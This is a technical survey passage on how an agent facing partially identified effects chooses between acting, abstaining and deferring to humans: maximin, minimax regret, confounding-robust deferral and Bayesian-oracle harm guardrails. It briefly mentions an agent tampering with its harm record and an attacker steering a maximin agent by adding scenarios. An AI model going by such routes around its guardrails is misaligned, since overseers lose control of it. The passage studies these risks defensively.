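When the status quo is itself uncertain, it matters whether the agent protects the level of success or the improvement over a baseline. Jin and colleagues study both. To protect the level, the agent compares the worst result of treating with the worst result of not treating. To protect the improvement over no treatment, it compares the worst result of treating with the best result of not treating, which is a much harder test for treatment to pass. Jin and colleagues also prove that if an agent can use any policy and protects its improvement over a baseline, it keeps the baseline's decision whenever the bounds on the effect contain zero.

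If, as before, the agent has no earlier record and half of the untried failures resolved unaided, the success rate is between 0.42 and 0.82 from repairing everything and between 0.20 and 0.80 from never repairing. Jin and colleagues analyse another option in an extension, which is to let people keep choosing as they did in the log. Its success rate needs no bounds because it can be calculated directly from the log as 0.42 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.62.

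| Option | Worst success rate | Worst change from never repairing | Worst change from the engineers' practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair every failure | 0.42 | −0.38 | −0.20 |
| Never repair | 0.20 | 0 | −0.42 |
| Leave it to the engineers | 0.62 | −0.18 | 0 |

An agent that maximizes the guaranteed level of the outcome leaves the choice to the engineers, or repairs everything if they are unavailable. Given the same log, an agent that maximizes the guaranteed improvement over "never repair" repairs nothing. In the first column, leaving the choice to the engineers scores much higher than the other options, even after subtracting 0.03 for their time. An agent can defer in this way to a human who doesn't know the right answer, as long as it can see that human's record.

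Jin and colleagues also found that the two criteria led to different policies when applied to a study of job training for 9,223 disadvantaged adults in the United States. A policy that assumed no hidden confounding would have trained nearly everyone. The agent guarding improvement would have trained almost nobody once Λ reached 1.5, because the lower bound on the effect was below zero for nearly every person. At Λ = 2, the agent guarding the level would still have trained people with at least 10.5 years of schooling and earnings below $35,144. In simulations with known confounding, guarding improvement gave better average results when the assumed Λ was below the true value, and guarding the level did better when the assumed Λ was above it.

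Maximising the worst-case outcome level can also lead to more use of a programme than the ordinary analysis, which assumes no hidden confounding. For Head Start, a US preschool programme for poor families, the ordinary analysis produced a policy that enrolled no children. With Λ = 3.6, the robust policy enrolled a disadvantaged group and recommended no preschool for most others.

The baseline can be an existing rule rather than "do nothing". In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021) start from a rule that always treats identical cases identically. Nobody below its threshold has ever received the treatment, so the data contain no comparison to reweight. They assume that the effect changes gradually between similar cases, which bounds it beyond the threshold. Because the existing rule's payoff is known, maximising the worst payoff is equivalent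 to maximising the worst improvement, and the new rule is never worse than the old one if the assumption holds. The agent gives up at most an amount proportional to the width of the remaining uncertainty. In one of their artificial examples, the safe policy raised welfare by 2.5%, compared with 4.2% for the best possible policy.

The paper's real example is a risk assessment for people awaiting trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge saw the assessment in 948 of 1,891 cases, chosen at random. It flags an arrested person as at elevated risk of a violent offence if they score 4 points or more, and the highest score in the data was 6. At an 80% confidence level, the method raised the threshold to 6 if a violent offence was treated as between 1 and 11 times as bad as a flag, which would remove 95% of flags. At 11 times or more, it kept the threshold at 4. For the separate recommendation on cash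 bail, the data were too noisy to justify any change.

The new threshold results partly from the loss the researchers assigned to a flag, since the effects of flagging remained ambiguous. When they assigned a greater loss to violence, the method kept the old flag without proof that it prevents violence. A baseline method requires proof before a change, so a poor existing rule can survive because nobody can show that its replacement is safe.

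### Only the plausible worst case

Another way to moderate maximin is to discard states that the data have made improbable, as Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter did in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability passes a chosen level. It picks the policy with the best worst-case result among those models. Given an assumption about its set of models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, not cause any kind of event that has never happened before. Pessimism discourages the agent from trying anything new, so it sometimes hands control to a human mentor and learns from what the mentor does. These handovers become less frequent over time, and the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's.

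*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea to block individual actions. In its framework, a theory gives a probability for every observation and for harm. For each proposed action, a guardrail finds the highest probability of harm among the theories that remain plausible, and rejects the action if that probability is above a threshold. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all higher-ranked theories.

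Write P for the prior probability of the true theory and δ for the acceptable chance of error. If α is less than δ × P, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the true risk, at any time or for any action. The argument runs as follows:

1. Misleading data can lower the posterior of the true theory, but one divided by that posterior never rises on average. It follows that the chance of the posterior ever dropping below δ × P is at most δ.
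2. The combined posterior in the definition cannot exceed 1, so every theory with a posterior of at least α counts as plausible. Since α is less than δ × P, the true theory stays on the list with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. While the true theory is on the list, the highest probability of harm on the list is at least the true one.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm's average reward depended on a hidden string of ten zeros and ones, and the machine exploded if a reward was too high, so profit and safety conflicted. Over 10,000 rounds of up to 25 choices, a guardrail with α near zero rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values of α, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged the probability of harm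 over all theories.

There are 1,024 possible strings, all equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee needs an α below about 0.00005. At values that low, the guardrail blocks nearly everything. The theorem is sound, but the settings it covers were hardly usable in this experiment. At higher values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of dangerous actions.

Partial identification causes a further difficulty. Where the log cannot distinguish between values, the filter depends on the prior as heavily as the expected-value rule does. Suppose an agent considers ten equally likely values of q, the success rate the repair would have had in the untried cases: 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The log is equally likely under all ten, so each still has a posterior probability of 10% after a million entries. With α at 0.1 or less, all of them remain plausible, the worst effect is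 −0.06, and the agent does not act. Now suppose its prior gave the two values below 0.2, at which the repair does harm, a combined probability of one in a million. With α at 0.001, the filter excludes them from the start. The worst remaining effect is +0.02 and the agent acts, although no evidence counted against the excluded values.

The paper also gives a simpler bound for independent observations, which uses the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and probability of harm. This bound requires every theory to predict a different distribution of data, so it does not apply to the repair log.

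Indistinguishable theories help in one respect. A theory about whether harm occurs and a theory about whether the system records harm make the same predictions until the recording fails. A guardrail with a small enough α keeps both, so if tampering with the record counts as harm under the first theory, the agent can avoid even a first act of tampering.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and others, 2025) takes the idea further by proposing a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. One purpose of the system is to serve as a guardrail on other AI agents. To build such a guardrail, developers would still need to estimate posteriors over enormous numbers of theories, limit overcaution, and stop the agent from exploiting errors in the learned estimate of harm.

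### When the truth is on no list

These guarantees assume that one of the agent's theories is true. The real world includes people and other agents at least as complicated as the agent itself, so no list of complete theories is likely to contain the true one. Infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical programme that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, allows incomplete hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions that fixes some features of the world and leaves others open. The agent values a policy by its worst average payoff within the set. Under suitable conditions, if the world satisfies one of the hypotheses, the agent eventually does at least as well as that hypothesis guarantees, even if it never learns the features left open. One such hypothesis for the repair log would fix the 60% and the 70% and leave q open. An agent that relied on it would abstain,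 as in the original example.

### When inaction is the danger

In the repair example, maximin protects the service because abstaining is assumed to yield exactly 0 in every state. Suppose the designer adds a state in which unrepaired faults spread and only 30% of failures resolve by themselves, while the repair would still fix between 42% and 82%. Abstaining now guarantees a success rate of 0.30, acting 0.42 and deferring 0.39, so under maximin the agent repairs everything without asking anyone. The theorem about ignoring data no longer applies, because the status quo is at its worst in a state where the new policy is better.

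Maximin ignores probabilities, so including the added state turns an agent that never acts into one that always does, however unlikely that state is. Anyone who can add scenarios to the agent's list, including an attacker, can change its behaviour this way. If the designer leaves out a state that is real, the agent abstains while the faults spread. Maximin is therefore safe only where doing nothing is safe and the agent's model of doing nothing is correct. This is plausible for an optional repair, but much less so for an agent that has to keep a failing system running.

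## The minimax-regret position: never be far from the best choice

The minimax-regret rule judges each option against the best one available in the same state. A state that is bad whatever the agent does therefore counts for little, because no choice could have improved it much. In the notation used for the other rules, with b running over all the options, the agent looks for

min꜀ maxₛ [ max_b w(b, s) − w(c, s) ]

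Manski argues for this rule because a choice with small maximum regret is close to the best choice in every state, and finding it requires no prior. He adds that the rule coincides with maximin in special cases, mainly when the best achievable payoff is the same in every state. In the repair example, the best achievable payoff ranges from 0 to 0.32, so the two rules can differ.

Savage proposed the minimax-regret rule in 1951, when he complained that maximin was too pessimistic. In the earlier example of 100 randomised trials, a maximin agent never acts. Manski, in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, reports that if the success rate could be anything from 0 to 1, the minimax-regret rule is close to comparing the success rate in the trials with that of the status quo. The agent would start repairing at around 51 successes. The two rules differ because regret counts both kinds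 of mistake, repairing when it does harm and failing to repair when it would help. As *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) explains, the regret of a decision rule in a given state is the probability that it picks the worse option, multiplied by the loss from doing so. Never repairing has no regret if the repair does harm, but has a regret of 0.40 if the repair would have fixed 90% of failures.

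### The rule for known bounds

Suppose the log is so long that the agent knows the bounds on the effect, L below zero and U above it, and can apply the repair to a fraction a of failures. If t is positive, repairing everything would have been best, and the agent falls short by (1 − a)t, which is largest at t = U. If t is negative, it falls short by −at, which is largest at t = L. Raising a reduces the first shortfall and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

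(1 − a)U = −aL, which gives a = U/(U − L)

The maximum regret is then −UL/(U − L). In the repair example, a = 0.32/0.40 = 0.8, and the maximum regret is 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.064. An agent that repairs four in five failures, chosen at random, does at most 6.4 percentage points worse than the best choice.

Such hedging is not always possible. Manski contrasts a health agency, which can divide its patients between two treatments, with a clinician, who must choose one treatment for a single patient. If the designer bars hedging, the agent acts, because its largest possible regret is 0.08 if it acts and 0.32 if it abstains. It accepts a possible harm because the benefit it might miss is four times as large. A designer who finds this too bold can weight harm more heavily, but the agent will abstain only if harm counts more than four times as much as benefit.

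Minimax regret also requires meaningful differences between payoffs, because regret is a difference between payoffs. If the designer cares about the logarithm of the success rate instead of the rate itself, the fraction of failures repaired falls from 80% to 71%, according to a formula from Manski. The same change doesn't affect the maximin choice, which depends only on the order of payoffs.

### Adding a human to the options

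The regret of deferring is 0.03, the deduction for involving the human, whatever the effect. That is below 0.064, so the agent defers. Deferring in only some cases would raise the maximum regret, because it would then be a weighted average of 0.03 and a value of at least 0.064. In general, the agent defers if the deduction is less than −UL/(U − L). If the designer has barred hedging, the threshold in this example is 0.08 instead.

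| Option | Average payoff (even-spread prior) | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.08 |
| Act in 80% of cases | 0.096 | −0.064 | 0.064 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Defer | 0.098 | −0.03 | 0.03 |

On the same facts, the Bayesian with an evenly spread prior acts, the maximin agent abstains and the minimax-regret agent defers. If the minimax-regret agent could only act or abstain, it would split its cases between the two, but when it can also defer, it sends every case to the human. This is consistent with Stoye (2006), *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Incomplete Data and Many Treatments*, which shows that minimax regret may give everyone the same treatment when three or more treatments are undominated.

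*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) contains an example with the same structure. A delivery robot carrying 1,000 cupcakes falls down some stairs and has broken either one cupcake or ten. Continuing is worth 10,000 if one is broken and −10,000 if ten are, and going back for new ones is worth 0. The robot can also open the container and count, which tells it what to do but lowers its payoff by 4,999. With U = 10,000 and L = −10,000, the formula gives a maximum regret of 5,000 for the best split between continuing and going back. Checking has a maximum regret of 4,999, so the robot checks. An expected-value robot also checks if it thinks both cases are equally likely, but not if it gives either case a probability of 51%.

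The threshold of 0.064 is also the most that knowing the sign of t could be worth to a Bayesian under any prior on the range. The prior that reaches this maximum puts 80% on −0.08 and 20% on +0.32. Under it, acting and abstaining both average zero, while someone who knew the sign would average 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.064. The agent therefore values the human's knowledge as if it held this prior, though few designers would defend an 80% chance of harm as a belief. Manski's claim that the rule needs no prior is true in the sense that nobody has to state one, but the agent's choice can still match that of a Bayesian with a pessimistic prior.

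Halpern and Leung suggest a compromise in which the agent considers many priors but gives less weight to those that predicted the data badly. As evidence accumulates from a stable source, the weights concentrate on one prior and the agent ends up maximising expected value. The repair log would never narrow beliefs about q, the repair's success rate in the untried cases, in this way, because every value of q predicts the log equally well.

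How often the agent defers depends on how much hidden confounding the designer allows for. Up to a sensitivity parameter Λ of 3.5, the repair is certain to do no overall harm, and the agent applies it everywhere. Between 3.5 and 6, the bounds contain zero but the possible harm is small, and hedging has a maximum regret below 0.03. At Λ = 5, for example, the agent repairs 92.5% of failures, with a maximum regret of 0.022. Above 6, the agent defers.

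Minimax regret also handles a dangerous status quo better than maximin does. Adding the state in which unrepaired faults spread made the maximin agent switch from never repairing to always repairing. In that state, the repair's effect lies between +0.12 and +0.52. The largest regret rises to 0.52 for abstaining and only from 0.064 to 0.069 for the best split, while it stays at 0.03 for deferring. The minimax-regret agent therefore keeps deferring, provided the human would also judge correctly in the added state.

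### When the estimate is noisy

With a short log, the agent has only an estimate Y, which is normally distributed around μ with standard deviation σ. As before, the true effect lies within k of μ. The agent has to fix its decision rule before it sees Y, and its regret in each state is an average over the values Y might take.

The simplest rule is to act exactly when Y is positive. Write Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The agent then fails to act with probability Φ(−μ/σ). If the true effect is positive, the worst it can be for a given μ is μ + k, so the largest regret at that μ is

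(μ + k) × Φ(−μ/σ)

Negative effects give the mirror image. At μ = 0, the slope of this expression is

1/2 − k/(σ√(2π))

which is zero when k = σ√(π/2), or about 1.25σ. If k is smaller, the slope is positive, so the worst state has μ above zero. There the estimate usually has the right sign, and the agent goes wrong only through bad luck. If k is larger, the worst state has μ below zero while the true effect is positive. There the estimate usually has the wrong sign, and following it faithfully leads the agent astray more than half the time.

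The remedy is to follow the estimate less faithfully. Suppose the agent adds random noise to Y, raising its standard deviation from σ to τ, and acts if the sum is positive. The slope at μ = 0 becomes 1/2 − k/(τ√(2π)), which is zero when τ² = 2k²/π. The agent therefore needs noise with variance 2k²/π − σ². For a given Y, it acts with probability

Φ( Y / √(2k²/π − σ²) )

The logarithm of the regret is a concave function of μ, so a zero slope marks the highest point, and the maximum regret is k/2. No rule can do better. If μ is zero, the effect may be +k or −k, and Y has the same distribution in both cases. A rule that acts with average probability a has a regret of (1 − a)k in one case and ak in the other, and at least one of these is k/2 or more. (This is one of infinitely many optimal rules when k is above the switch point, as Montiel Olea and colleagues prove.)

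With σ = 1, the agent switches from following the sign of Y to adding noise at k = 1.25. At k = 1 it acts on any positive estimate, even 0.01, when the estimated bounds would be −0.99 and +1.01. Its maximum regret is about 0.51. At k = 2 the added noise has a standard deviation of 1.24, so the agent acts with probability 0.5 at Y = 0 and about 0.79 at Y = 1. Its maximum regret is 1, compared with 1.05 if it followed the sign of Y. This small gain grows as σ shrinks, and the maximum regret from following the sign approaches twice that from adding noise.

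In the repair example, σ is about 0.04 with only 100 logged failures, which puts the switch point at about 0.05. Since k is 0.20, well above that point, the agent hedges. With an endless log and an estimate of 0.12, the formula gives a repair probability of Φ(0.12/0.16), or 77%, while the rule for known bounds gave 80%. They differ because the formula is fixed in advance to limit regret at the worst μ, which is zero, where the regret is 0.10. At μ = 0.12, repairing 77% of failures has a maximum regret of 0.072. This is more than the 0.064 from repairing 80%, but it is well under 0.10, so reducing it would not improve the worst case. Opocher makes the general point that a minimax-regret guarantee covers the procedure for producing recommendations, not the particular recommendation it produces.

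The difference matters much more for deferral. If μ is zero, any chance of acting or abstaining raises the maximum regret above 0.03, because the agent cannot get below k/2 = 0.10 without the human. Under normal noise, a rule that sometimes acts for some value of μ also sometimes acts at μ = 0. The only minimax-regret rule fixed in advance is therefore to always defer, even when the data leave almost no doubt that the repair helps. This rule shares maximin's fault of ignoring the data, though it makes the agent always ask rather than never act. A designer can avoid this by having the agent recalculate its regret from the bounds after seeing the data. The agent then stops deferring when its maximum regret from deciding without the human is below 0.03.

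Manski mentions that Stoye found another case in 2009 in which minimax regret ignores the data. Suppose the agent records a continuous feature of each failure, such as temperature, and assumes nothing about how the effect at one temperature relates to the effect at another. Past failures then provide no information about a new one. To learn from its log, the agent needs some assumption that links similar failures.

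### From one estimate to real data

In 2012, Stoye solved the normal model for experiments whose subjects differ from the people a policy will reach or do not all comply with their assigned treatment. Yata's *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) extends the solution to many estimates at once and to unknowns as complicated as a curve. It requires the set of possible states to be convex and to contain the mirror image of each state in it.

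Yata's method looks for the hardest version of the problem. Let ω(ε) be the largest effect that is possible when the average data lie within a distance ε of zero. A larger ε allows a larger loss, but it also makes the data more informative. The hardest case strikes the worst balance between the two, by maximising ω(ε) × Φ(−ε/σ). The optimal rule hedges when

σ < 2φ(0) × ω(0)/ω′(0)

where φ(0), about 0.40, is the height of the normal curve at its centre and ω′(0) is the slope of ω at zero. In the model above, ω(ε) = k + ε, and the condition reduces to k > σ√(π/2). The rule bases its decision on a single weighted sum of the data. When it does not hedge, its weights put more emphasis on avoiding bias, and less on reducing variance, than those of the linear estimator with the smallest worst-case squared error.

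Yata applies the method to a programme in Burkina Faso that built primary schools in 132 villages between 2005 and 2008. The education ministry had scored 293 nominated villages and chosen the highest-ranking ones. Yata asks whether to build schools in the top 20% of the villages that missed out. If we assume that enrolment changes gradually with the score, the data bound the effect of building there but don't determine it exactly. For a plausible range of limits on how fast enrolment can change with the score, the minimax-regret choice is not to build, because the schools would not be cost-effective.

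Yata's exact result assumes normal noise with a known variance. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, justify the normal model as a large-sample approximation for many other kinds of data. As the sample grows, σ shrinks but k does not, so in an ordinary limit the trade-off between them disappears and too many rules look optimal. They therefore let k shrink in the approximation at the same rate as σ, in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. This is a mathematical device and does not mean that real bounds narrow. They centre the approximation at the point where regret with known bounds is greatest, which is μ = 0 in the repair example.

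The same paper also covers states that are not mirror images, such as when a tax pays for a public benefit but reduces what consumers gain from a good by an amount that the data only bound. The two bounds then change at different rates as the estimate changes. The agent still hedges when the bounds are wide relative to the noise and follows a cut-off when they are narrow, but the cut-off is generally no longer zero.

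Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend the normal-model rule when noise and partial identification matter about equally. When data are so abundant that noise is negligible, they recommend putting the estimated bounds directly into U/(U − L). For a long repair log, this gives 80% rather than 77%.

### When an extra option reverses the ranking

In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff objected that minimax regret can violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option should not change how an agent ranks the others. Suppose the effect of the repair is either −0.08 or +0.32, and the designer has barred hedging. The agent then gets a third option, swapping the failed component for a spare, which does well if the repair would do harm and badly if the repair would help.

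| Option | Payoff if t = −0.08 | Payoff if t = +0.32 | Largest regret without the swap | Largest regret with the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | −0.08 | +0.32 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Swap | +0.30 | −0.40 | – | 0.72 |

The agent repairs when the swap is unavailable but leaves the failures alone when the swap is added, although it would never choose the swap itself. Neither an expected-value agent nor a maximin agent can reverse itself like this, because each scores an option without looking at the others. Halpern and Leung therefore define regret relative to a menu, the set of options on offer. A new option changes the regret of the others only if it is the best one in some state. Deferring is not the best option in any state of the original example, so adding it could not have changed the order of acting and abstaining.

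The reply to Chernoff is that Savage's postulates lead to a single prior, so an agent without one must give up at least one postulate. Maximin gives up the requirement that mixing plans with a third plan never changes their order. Minimax regret keeps a version of that requirement, since mixing every option on the menu with the same extra plan shrinks all regrets in proportion and leaves the choice unchanged. It gives up menu independence instead. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses violations of the independence of irrelevant alternatives to identify when an agent perceives ambiguity. On this view, menu dependence reflects the ambiguity the agent perceives, and requiring menu independence means requiring the agent to behave as if it had a prior.

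Other axiomatic work suggests that no rule has every desirable property. Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, lists eight properties that a rational criterion should have and notes that none of the common criteria has all eight. A repeated form of minimax regret does, but only for problems that meet certain conditions. Puppe and Schlag (2006) show that John Milnor's 1954 axioms for maximin single it out only if the payoffs achievable in different states overlap, and that the case for minimax regret depends similarly on overlap.

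Menu dependence can still cause problems in a working agent, even though the reply answers the charge of incoherence. Software agents often assemble their options from the installed tools, so adding a tool can change what an agent does with the existing ones. The designer cannot simply remove the swap as a bad option, because it is not dominated.

Deferral gives some protection, but how much depends on which options the human can choose. If the human can choose from the whole menu, including the swap, deferring still has a regret of 0.03 in both states, and the agent defers with or without the new tool. If the human can only approve or refuse the repair, deferring has a regret of 0.33 in the state where the swap would have been best. The largest regret from abstaining is slightly lower, at 0.32, so the agent stops asking and leaves the failures unrepaired.

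## The deferral position: act only when the bounds favour one action

Under the fourth position, the agent acts on its own only when the bounds favour one action, and leaves other cases to the people who chose the actions in the log, if they are still available. These people know more than the log contains. A hidden factor can bias the log only if it influenced their choices, so they must have noticed it, or something connected with it, even though nobody recorded it.

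*Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (Gao and Yin, 2023) gives a small example. Suppose half of all cases have a feature that a human can see but the log omits. Treating a case is worth 2 if it has the feature and 0 if it does not. Leaving it untreated is worth 0 with the feature and 1 without. The human treats 80% of the cases with the feature and 20% of the others, for an average value of 1.2. Treating every case would average 1.0, and treating none would average 0.5.

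The log is misleading because four in five of the treated cases had the feature, which raises their average result to 1.6. An agent that expected the same average from treating everyone would replace the human, and the average result would fall from 1.2 to 1.0 instead of rising to 1.6. An agent that allowed for hidden confounding with a sensitivity parameter Λ of 4, the true value in this example, would calculate a worst case of 1.0 for treating everyone and would keep the human. No policy based only on the recorded features can average more than 1.0.

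Gao and Yin conclude that a case should go to the human whenever the human's expected result, minus a penalty for asking, is better than the agent's. In the example, that is true for any penalty below 0.2. The log shows how well the human does, because it contains the results of the human's own decisions, but it only bounds how well the agent would do.

### The interval rule

The simplest deferral rule uses only the bounds. For each set of recorded features, the agent computes a lower bound L and an upper bound U on the average effect among cases that share those features. It acts if L is above zero, keeps the status quo if U is below zero, and otherwise defers.

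Jesson, Mindermann and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding*, proposed using such intervals in medicine, where they thought making no recommendation might be better than making a highly uncertain one. Deferring could mean asking an expert, using a safe default or collecting more data. Their intervals widen because the data contain few similar patients, because similar patients all received the same treatment, or because hidden factors may have influenced who was treated. They measure the first two by how much an ensemble of neural networks disagrees, and set the third through Λ. The remedy depends on the cause. An expert who saw the hidden factors can help with the third, but may know no more than the agent about a type of patient nobody has seen before.

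Jesson and colleagues also simulated the effect of misjudging Λ, with "do not treat" as the fallback wherever the interval contained zero. When the true log Λ was 1.5 and they assumed 0.5, the error in the policy's average result was about ten times as large as when the two values were swapped. Assuming too little confounding makes the intervals too narrow, so the agent acts where it should have held back.

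Jesson and colleagues tested deferral on data from the Infant Health and Development Program, a randomised trial of child care and home visits for premature babies with low birth weight. The babies' features and treatments are real, but a computer generates the outcomes, so researchers know which treatment is better for each child. They hid one feature from the model, then varied the share of cases it deferred and counted its mistakes on the rest.

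*B-Learner* (Oprescu, Dorn and colleagues, 2023) repeated this test with a new method for estimating the bounds. The neural-network version of this method and Jesson and colleagues' method made the fewest mistakes, with very similar results. The score covers only the cases the agent decided itself, so it leaves out any mistakes by the expert and any time or money spent asking. It can show whether an agent defers the right cases first, but not how many it should defer.

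The number of deferred cases can be large even when hidden confounding is moderate. Oprescu and colleagues also estimated how eligibility for a 401(k), an American retirement savings plan, affects people's wealth. With log Λ at 0.6 (Λ of about 1.8), the lower bound on the effect was negative for about half of the 9,915 people in the data. An agent following the interval rule could therefore defer up to about half of these cases, although earlier studies that assumed no hidden confounding had found a strong positive effect.

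In the repair example, the effect lies between −0.08 and +0.32, so the agent defers. If the penalty for asking is 0.03, deferring is also the minimax-regret choice. But the interval rule doesn't depend on the penalty, so the agent would defer even if it were 0.10. Acting would then be better than deferring in every state, because the repair can lower the success rate by at most 0.08. The rule therefore selects a dominated option, which none of the other three positions would do here.

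The rule also does not account for the size of the possible harm. As Λ rises past 3.5, the lower bound falls just below zero, and the agent switches from repairing every failure to deferring every one. A minimax-regret agent that can hedge starts deferring only when Λ exceeds 6.

### Putting a cost on each choice

In *When to Act and When to Ask* (2024), Ghoummaid and Shalit replace the interval rule with a comparison of losses. Their method, CARED, learns from the log what to do and when to leave the decision to the expert. It assumes that the expert who will receive the deferred cases also made the decisions in the log.

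It begins by choosing a value of Λ and estimating bounds on the average outcome of each action, given a case's recorded features. Ghoummaid and Shalit use the bounds of Oprescu and colleagues for this. Write Y⁻(a) and Y⁺(a) for the lower and upper bounds under action a, where 1 means treating and 0 means not treating. The cost of each action is its worst-case regret:

cost of treating = Y⁺(0) − Y⁻(1)

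cost of not treating = Y⁺(1) − Y⁻(0)

For the repair log, these are 0.50 − 0.42 = 0.08 and 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32, the same as the largest regrets for acting and abstaining under the minimax-regret rule.

The cost of deferring depends on what the expert did in the logged case and on the outcome y that followed. Ghoummaid and Shalit offer two versions. The conservative cost is the lower bound for the action the expert did not take, minus y. The optimistic cost uses the upper bound instead, which makes deferring look more expensive and so leads to fewer deferrals. ("Optimistic" refers to confidence in the model, not in the expert.)

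The interval rule is a special case of this scheme. An agent follows it if it sets the cost of deferral to zero and chooses the option with the lowest cost, because the cost of treating is negative exactly when the effect is certain to be positive, and the cost of not treating is negative exactly when the effect is certain to be negative. CARED instead bases the cost of deferral on the expert's results.

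In the repair log, the human is now the team of engineers, who may make mistakes, rather than someone who always knows the sign of the effect. Suppose half of the failures they left alone resolved on their own. The conservative cost of deferring is then 0.50 − 0.70 = −0.20 on average for the repaired failures and 0.42 − 0.50 = −0.08 for the others, or about −0.15 overall. The optimistic cost is about +0.01. Both are below 0.08, so the agent defers. If the designer added a charge for the engineers' time, the agent would still defer at charges up to about 0.23 under the conservative version and about 0.07 under the optimistic version.

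CARED itself has no penalty for deferring. Ghoummaid and Shalit suggest adjusting Λ until the agent defers only as often as the organisation can handle. This is practical, but Λ then no longer represents a belief about hidden confounding, so the bounds can no longer be read as limits on the action's effect.

### How the agent learns from the costs

A new case arrives without an expert's decision or an outcome, so the agent has to learn a policy that depends only on recorded features. For each logged case, CARED gives every option a weight equal to the highest of the three costs minus that option's own cost. It then trains a model to minimise

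− Σ weight of option × log(probability the model gives that option)

In one of Ghoummaid and Shalit's examples, the bounds on the outcome are 1 to 5 without treatment and 4 to 9 with it. The actual outcomes would be 2 and 6.

| Option | Conservative cost | Optimistic cost |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 1 | 1 |
| Do not treat | 8 | 8 |
| Defer, when the expert treated | −5 | −1 |
| Defer, when the expert did not treat | 2 | 7 |

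If the expert treated the case, the conservative weights are 7 for treating, 0 for not treating and 13 for deferring, so the case pushes the model towards deferring. If the expert did not treat it, the weights are 7, 0 and 6, so the case pushes the model towards treating. The loss is easier to minimise than the costs, and Ghoummaid and Shalit show that minimising it also leads to the option with the lowest average cost. They adapted this result from work by Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag on classifiers that can defer, where the training data include the right answers.

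The two versions can disagree when many cases share these features and bounds. Suppose the average outcome is 6 where the expert treated and 2 where the expert did not. The conservative version defers if the expert treated more than one case in seven, and the optimistic version only if the expert treated more than three in four. If the expert treated 30% of the cases, the expert's average result is 3.2, while treating everyone would give at least 4. The log and the bounds together show that the expert does worse than treating everyone, but the conservative version still defers because it uses the best case for the alternative when it scores an action and the worst case when it scores the expert.

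Ghoummaid and Shalit find that the conservative version does better when the expert is right and the optimistic version does better when the expert is wrong. A designer therefore needs some idea of how good the expert is before choosing between them.

### A guarantee for individual cases

Ghoummaid and Shalit prove that CARED does at least as well as both the expert and the interval rule, under a condition they call validity. To compare it with the expert, they consider a case in which treatment is better and the bounds contain both potential outcomes.

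1. If the expert treated the case, the cost of not treating is positive, because Y⁺(1) is at least as high as the outcome with treatment and Y⁻(0) is no higher than the outcome without it.
2. The conservative cost of deferring is negative, because Y⁻(0) is below the outcome that the expert achieved.
3. Not treating is therefore never the cheapest option. The agent either treats or defers to an expert who treats, and the result is the same.
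4. If the expert did not treat the case, the agent cannot do worse than the expert, who already chose the worse of two actions.

The condition is much stronger than what the method's bounds provide. The method bounds the average outcome among cases with the same features, and individual outcomes can fall outside those bounds. Oprescu and colleagues prove only that their bounds are valid on average. The condition almost never holds for yes-or-no outcomes. A repair either works or fails, so its outcome is 1 or 0, and neither number lies between 0.42 and 0.82.

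The proof also assumes the agent can choose the lowest-cost option separately for each logged case, using the expert's action and its outcome. A deployed agent has neither and must treat all cases with the same features alike. In the example with the 30% treatment rate, choosing case by case would give the best result every time, while the learned policy would defer every case. The theorem shows that the costs favour better choices when the bounds contain the individual outcomes. It does not guarantee that a deployed agent will do at least as well as the expert, so the case for CARED rests mainly on its experiments.

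### What the experiments found

Ghoummaid and Shalit ran their first experiment on synthetic data, with 10 trials of 2,000 training cases and 10,000 test cases each. The true log Λ was 2.5, so hidden factors changed the odds of treatment by a factor of about 12. They varied the assumed log Λ from 0.01 to 4. CARED did better than the expert at every value and better than all the other learned policies. Gao and Yin's method, and a method by Kallus and Zhou that never defers, beat the expert only when the assumed value was fairly close to the true one.

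The simulated expert was very well informed. The hidden factor was whether treatment was the better option for that case. It multiplied the expert's odds of choosing treatment by 12 if so and divided them by 12 if not. An expert who would otherwise have treated half of the cases would therefore choose correctly 92% of the time. Deferral should do well under these conditions. The experiment provides much less evidence about experts who respond to hidden factors that have little to do with the outcome, or who misread them.

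The second experiment used 1,000 versions of the infant-health data. Ghoummaid and Shalit changed the expert's decisions so that they were always right when the mother had worked during pregnancy (59% of cases), and left the other decisions unchanged. CARED again beat the expert at every assumed Λ, and for reasonable values it also beat the other methods. It did best when it deferred about 60% of cases, close to the share in which the expert was always right. At very high values of Λ, its performance moved towards the expert's.

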